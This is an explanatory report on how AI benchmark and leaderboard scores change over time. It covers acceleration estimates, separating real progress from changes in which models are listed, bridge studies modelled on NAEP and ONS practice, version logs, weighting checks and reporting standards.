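The September comparison depends heavily on one old model, GPT-4. The slower trend is a straight line through ten record holders, and it rises by 6.4 points a year. GPT-4 is the only one of the ten from 2023. The record rose by 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then by 11 points over the following year. Without GPT-4, the line rises by 10.8 points a year, and the ratio of the faster trend to the slower one falls from 2.2 to 1.3.

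That isn't a reason to drop GPT-4, since progress may really have been slow in 2023. But its score is uncertain, with an interval of 120.8 to 130.1. If the true value were at the bottom of that range and the other scores stayed the same, the slower rate would be 8.8 points a year and the ratio 1.6. The December analysis used data going back to 2021, but those early scores are even less certain. For example, GPT-3.5's interval was 104 to 122.

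Selective reporting and training for the test could explain only part of the acceleration. If the whole 3-point gap between the two groups of benchmarks had built up between September 2024 and late 2025, it would account for about 2.5 points a year. Reasoning models would still be gaining nearly 12 points a year, well above 6.

The assumption of a single ability matters more. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests. It found none in the fourth, an index based on WeirdML, where models get only five attempts and no outside tools. That index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

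The three measures that accelerated are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers and developers can easily train models by trial and error. The evidence that progress has sped up is therefore good in those fields but much weaker for abilities that are harder to check.

More frequent releases don't explain the result. A developer that releases a model every month sets records sooner than one that saves its improvements for a yearly release, even if both progress at the same speed. Epoch reached the same broad conclusions when it used only the main numbered releases and when it filled in daily values between records.

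But the choice of scale can reverse them. On datamager's scale, the frontier rose by nearly 1,200 points from early 2023 to o1 in December 2024, or more than 600 a year. Growth then slowed to about 420 points a year, with a rise of 700 over the next 20 months. On the ECI, growth sped up after the same model, from about 9 points a year to 13. The replay's early rate is probably the less reliable figure, because it comes from 2025 leaderboards, whose tests suited stronger models than those of 2023.

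## Reporting that separates real change from changed membership

A report on a changed score should first state what the score describes, because that determines which part of the membership must stay fixed.

| The claim is about | Hold fixed | Report alongside |
|---|---|---|
| One model | Tasks, raters, weights and settings, plus the rivals if the score is a win rate | The exact version of the model |
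| The frontier | Tasks, raters and weights | The number of models that entered |
| The field | Tasks, raters, weights and the rule for listing a model | Every entry and exit |
| What users meet | The standard for marking answers | How usage shifted |

More can change in the last row than in any other. Suppose 90% of one model's replies are safe and 96% of another's, and the second model's share of conversations grows from 20% to 70%. The share of all replies that are safe then rises from 91.2% to 94.2%, which makes users safer even though neither model has improved.

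Many researchers test particular models but draw conclusions about AI in general. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 papers that test language models and estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts generalize this way. The median paper's model was about 10 points behind the frontier on Epoch's scale at the time of testing. Among papers that state when they ran their tests, the median gap was 3.5 points.

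### An account of entries and exits

Suppose a leaderboard of ten models averages 60. Two models that average 52 leave, and the eight that stay average 62. Four new models averaging 71 then join, which brings the average to 65. A headline could announce a five-point improvement, but a three-line table would explain it better:

| Source of the change | Models | Effect on the average |
|---|---|---|
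| Continuing models | 8 | 0 |
| Exits | 2 | +2 |
| Entries | 4 | +3 |

Removing the two weak models lifts the average from 60 to 62. The entrants average 9 points more than the continuing models and make up a third of the new list, so they add 3 points. (Counting the entries before the exits would give +3.1 and +1.9, so a publisher should keep to one order.)

The 3 points from entries are real progress for someone asking how good the available models are. The 2 points from exits are real only if the two models have gone off the market, because removing a model from the publisher's list doesn't change what users can choose.

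Changes in the list of companies lowered the Foundation Model Transparency Index by 11 points in 2025. The same account attributes 2.6 of those points to companies leaving and 8.5 to companies joining.

An account that separates real change from changed membership takes little work, but it requires a public list of entries and exits with dates, final scores and reasons. Without the reasons, readers can't tell routine retirement from the removal of embarrassing results. The account also works only for averages of scores that don't depend on what else is on the list, so it can't be used for mean win rates.

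### Matched panels

The line for continuing models uses a matched panel, meaning the same models, tasks and raters in both periods. A publisher can usually calculate this line from existing scores.

A model whose weights are frozen should score the same on an unchanged test, apart from noise. If the scores of a panel of such models change, the likely cause is the tasks, the graders, the settings or a developer that altered a model without renaming it. The panel therefore checks the measurement but can't show progress that comes from new models. To measure that progress, a publisher can match developers instead of models, comparing the best model from each of the same eight companies in both periods.

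Matched panels have two weaknesses. The models that remain aren't typical, because publishers tend to retire weak and old models first. The panel also shrinks. If a quarter of its members leave at every revision, only 32% remain after four. Comparing each version only with the next keeps the panels larger, but small errors add up across the comparisons.

### Running old and new versions side by side

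A bridge run tests the same models under both the old and new versions of a suite, as METR did when it changed its tasks and software. School testing and price statistics have used this idea for longer.

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a survey of what American pupils know, moved its mathematics and reading tests from paper to tablets in 2017. According to NAEP, a random group of pupils still took the complete 2015 paper test that year, usually in the same schools where others used tablets. Statisticians first used the repeated questions to link the 2015 and 2017 paper results. Because the two groups of 2017 pupils were equivalent, the statisticians could then use the difference between the groups' results to link the paper and tablet tests.

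The National Center for Education Statistics, which runs the assessment, told Louisiana's school superintendent in a letter that roughly 40,000 pupils took it on paper and 150,000 on tablets for each subject and grade (NCES, 2018). On average, the paper group answered more questions correctly, by 1.9 to 5.3 percentage points depending on the subject and grade. Without the paper group, that gap could have been mistaken for a sudden decline in learning.

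A national correction may not suit every state, so NCES also compared the two versions in 208 combinations of place, subject and grade. It found 21 significant differences, compared with about ten expected by chance alone. Two remained significant after NCES adjusted for the number of comparisons. An AI index needs the same check across developers, since a revision can lower some models' scores far more than others'.

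When the assessment introduced a new device in 2024, its planners kept enough final-year pupils on the old device to continue the trend with that group alone if the link between the devices failed. Donoghue and Xu's *2024 NAEP Digital Device Bridge Study for Mathematics and Reading* reports a ratio of 13 pupils on the old device to 12 on the new one. The two groups' averages differed by only 0.4 points in mathematics and 0.5 in reading, well within the margin of error. The programme planned bridge studies again for its 2026 device change, according to NAGB's *May 2026 general session minutes and committee reports* (2026).

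Bridge studies don't always show whether scores changed because of the test or because of the test-takers. After the 2017 eighth-grade writing test, NCES could not determine whether a difference in performance came from the change of device or from the pupils' writing. A change in what the test measures is even harder to identify. *NAEP Framework and Trend Considerations* (2022) says that such a change is particularly hard to detect when the old and new abilities are highly correlated. Similarly, two AI tests could rank today's models identically but rank later models differently once developers start training for the new test.

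Britain's Office for National Statistics took a similar approach to prices. Before adding supermarket checkout data to its inflation figures in 2026, the ONS ran the new system in parallel for a year and recalculated past inflation as if it had used the new data since 2019. Annual consumer price inflation came out 0.03 percentage points lower on average, but the rounded headline figure changed in 39 of 66 months. The effect varied by year, from +0.04 points in 2021 to −0.09 in 2023.

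Two of the office's choices would suit AI indices. The comparison series already included the previous year's improvements, so the difference reflected only the new data. The office also published the estimated effect before the switch and did not revise its old figures, so readers know roughly how large the break is. The parallel run also served as a quality check. The Grocer reports that the estimated effect on retail price inflation in 2023 shrank from −0.11 points to −0.07 between April 2025 and the later analysis.

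### Version numbers, change logs and stored answers

With version numbers, readers can tell which scores are comparable. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends three-part numbers such as 1.0.0 in its guide *Best Practice* (2026). The first part changes after a significant redesign, the second after additions or adjustments and the third after bug fixes.

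A version number doesn't show how far scores moved. The update from version 4.0 to 4.1 of the Artificial Analysis index doubled the gap between GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6, although the numbering suggests a small change. A full change log therefore needs the measured effects on scores, as well as the date, the reason, the old and new weights, and every component added or removed. An entry might read: "Version 3.2: test X removed (saturated), test Y added at 10% weight; model P fell from 61 to 55, model Q from 48 to 40."

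Keeping such a log takes little work, apart from the runs needed to measure the effects. But the publisher can log only the changes it knows about. According to the same guide, a company hosting a model may run it in a degraded form, for example with compressed weights or a faulty configuration. Rerunning a few fixed questions every month would help detect this.

Stored answers let a publisher recalculate old scores after dropping faulty questions, changing weights or replacing a judge. The guide recommends keeping the full record of each test and of each LLM judge's grading, along with the model version, provider, code version and settings. Storage costs money, and files from private tests or real users need protection. Stored answers don't help with new questions, because the old models were never tested on them.

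### Categories and other weights

Results by category let readers see which part of a total changed and apply their own weights. Category scores are noisier than the total because each is based on fewer questions. If 1,000 questions are split equally into ten categories, the random error in each category's score is about three times as large as in the total. Results by category also don't show whether the questions within a category changed.

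With the category results, a publisher can check whether its headline depends on the weights. In this invented example, A leads B by half a point when each category counts for 25%:

| | Coding | Science | Writing | Long documents | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 55.0 |
| Model B | 55 | 58 | 56 | 49 | 54.5 |

If each weight can be anywhere from 15% to 35%, A's lead ranges from +3.7 to −2.7 points, so the order depends on what the reader values.

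The calculation takes minutes, but someone has to decide which weights are reasonable. The publisher should set the range before seeing the results, so that it doesn't choose one to protect its favourite conclusion. The check also can't reveal an ability that every test in the index misses, though comparing the index with a different one may help. Gringras and Salahshoor, for instance, use Arena ratings and the Artificial Analysis index to check results based mainly on Epoch's scale.

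### What reporting standards require

Current reporting standards cover versions better than membership. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), a proposed standard for reports on chemical and biological risks, requires the exact model version, the number of test questions, the grader model and the number of runs. One reason is that developers sometimes alter public tests. For example, OpenAI made the multiple-choice questions of a laboratory test called ProtocolQA open-ended for its o3 report. Readers can follow such a change only if the developer documents it well.

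In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark tests. One of its three parts covers analysis and reporting. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". *New Report*, which introduces the companion document AI 800-3, says that common ways of reporting results can confuse different notions of performance.

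Older documentation formats help less with comparisons over time. *Position* (2026), a paper on fairness testing, rates support for such comparisons as "limited" in model cards and "partial" in benchmark standards. The paper proposes a rival format with versioned prompts and test dates, so its ratings aren't neutral.

Compliance is poor where researchers have measured it. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the limit on answer length, was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation in the paper's scheme. Scores for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs came from only one party each, so outsiders could rarely compare two sources.

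On 180 pairs that both had reported, developers supplied none of the basic settings, while independent testers supplied 16.6%. These figures reflect only what the researchers' database captured, so some of the missing details may exist in other documents.

*Evaluation Cards* also has a field for whether a model or benchmark is still maintained, has been retired or has been replaced by a newer version. The field was empty for all 635 benchmarks. It is voluntary and the system is new, so this doesn't prove that publishers keep no such records.

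Papers often omit the testing date too. Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 18.4% of the papers whose full text they could analyse state when testing took place. In an audit they cite of 159 medical papers in leading journals, 50.9% gave the date and 96.9% gave the model version. They propose a 13-item checklist that journals and funders would enforce. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes reporting on outside audits of AI companies as inconsistent, even within one company, and cites analyses that found a decline in quality.

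### How researchers read leaderboards

Better records help only if readers notice them. In *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers about how they choose language models. All eight distrusted leaderboard rankings, but the study concludes that they still used the rankings as "weak priors", or rough guides for narrowing a search. Seven relied mainly on recommendations from colleagues.

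That conclusion looks too strong given the study's counts. Five of the eight participants had known little or nothing about leaderboards beforehand, and only three described using one as a filter. All eight were students or postdoctoral researchers recruited through one university and personal contacts, so the results may not apply to companies or governments.

Seven of the eight readers wanted prices next to the scores, five wanted results by task, and four wanted to know who the voters were. Some also asked for confidence intervals. The paper reports no requests for version histories or lists of retired models. All eight preferred arenas to fixed tests, although the voters, prompts and opponents behind an arena rating change constantly. Readers like these probably won't open a separate change log, so a publisher should put the version and the three-line account next to the headline score.

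### Withdrawn models, expensive reruns and private tests

Once a developer withdraws a model, publishers can recalculate its score from stored answers but can't test it on new questions, so they need to schedule bridge runs before the announced retirement date. Open-weight models are safer choices for a long-term panel because anyone can keep a copy. Weak models in the panel eventually score near zero on harder tests, so publishers have to add stronger ones while the older ones still give useful scores. If no model links two versions of a test, the chart should show a break instead of a continuous line.

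Evaluators who can't afford to rerun every model should still rerun a few as a bridge. If a full run costs $2,000 per model, rerunning all 100 models on a list would cost $200,000, while rerunning eight would cost $16,000. Testing those eight on a random quarter of the questions would cost $4,000 but double the random error from the choice of questions. The eight should include weak and strong models from several developers, because one conversion may not suit them all. Statistical linking can then estimate where the other models belong.

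A publisher can also score every new model on both versions for a few months. This adds strong models to the bridge that a panel of old models would lack. *Best Practice* leaves open whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice and which steps evaluators with small budgets should take first.

A publisher that keeps its test questions private can still report how many there are, their categories and how many it replaced. It can also publish a hash of each question, a short code that changes whenever the text changes and doesn't reveal the text. Adding secret random characters to each question before hashing it stops outsiders from checking guesses. If 850 of 1,000 hashes reappear in the next version, readers know that at least 85% of the questions stayed the same. Separate scores for the kept and new questions would then show how much of a change in the overall score came from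 the replacements.

Hashes can't show whether the new questions are good or harder than the old ones. When details are too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and printing that body's statement in the report. An outside organisation can also run the test itself. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen, starting with models that process images and text. Once a publisher permanently retires private questions, it can release them with the stored answers so that outsiders can check the old scores. Questions that still link one version to the next must stay secret.
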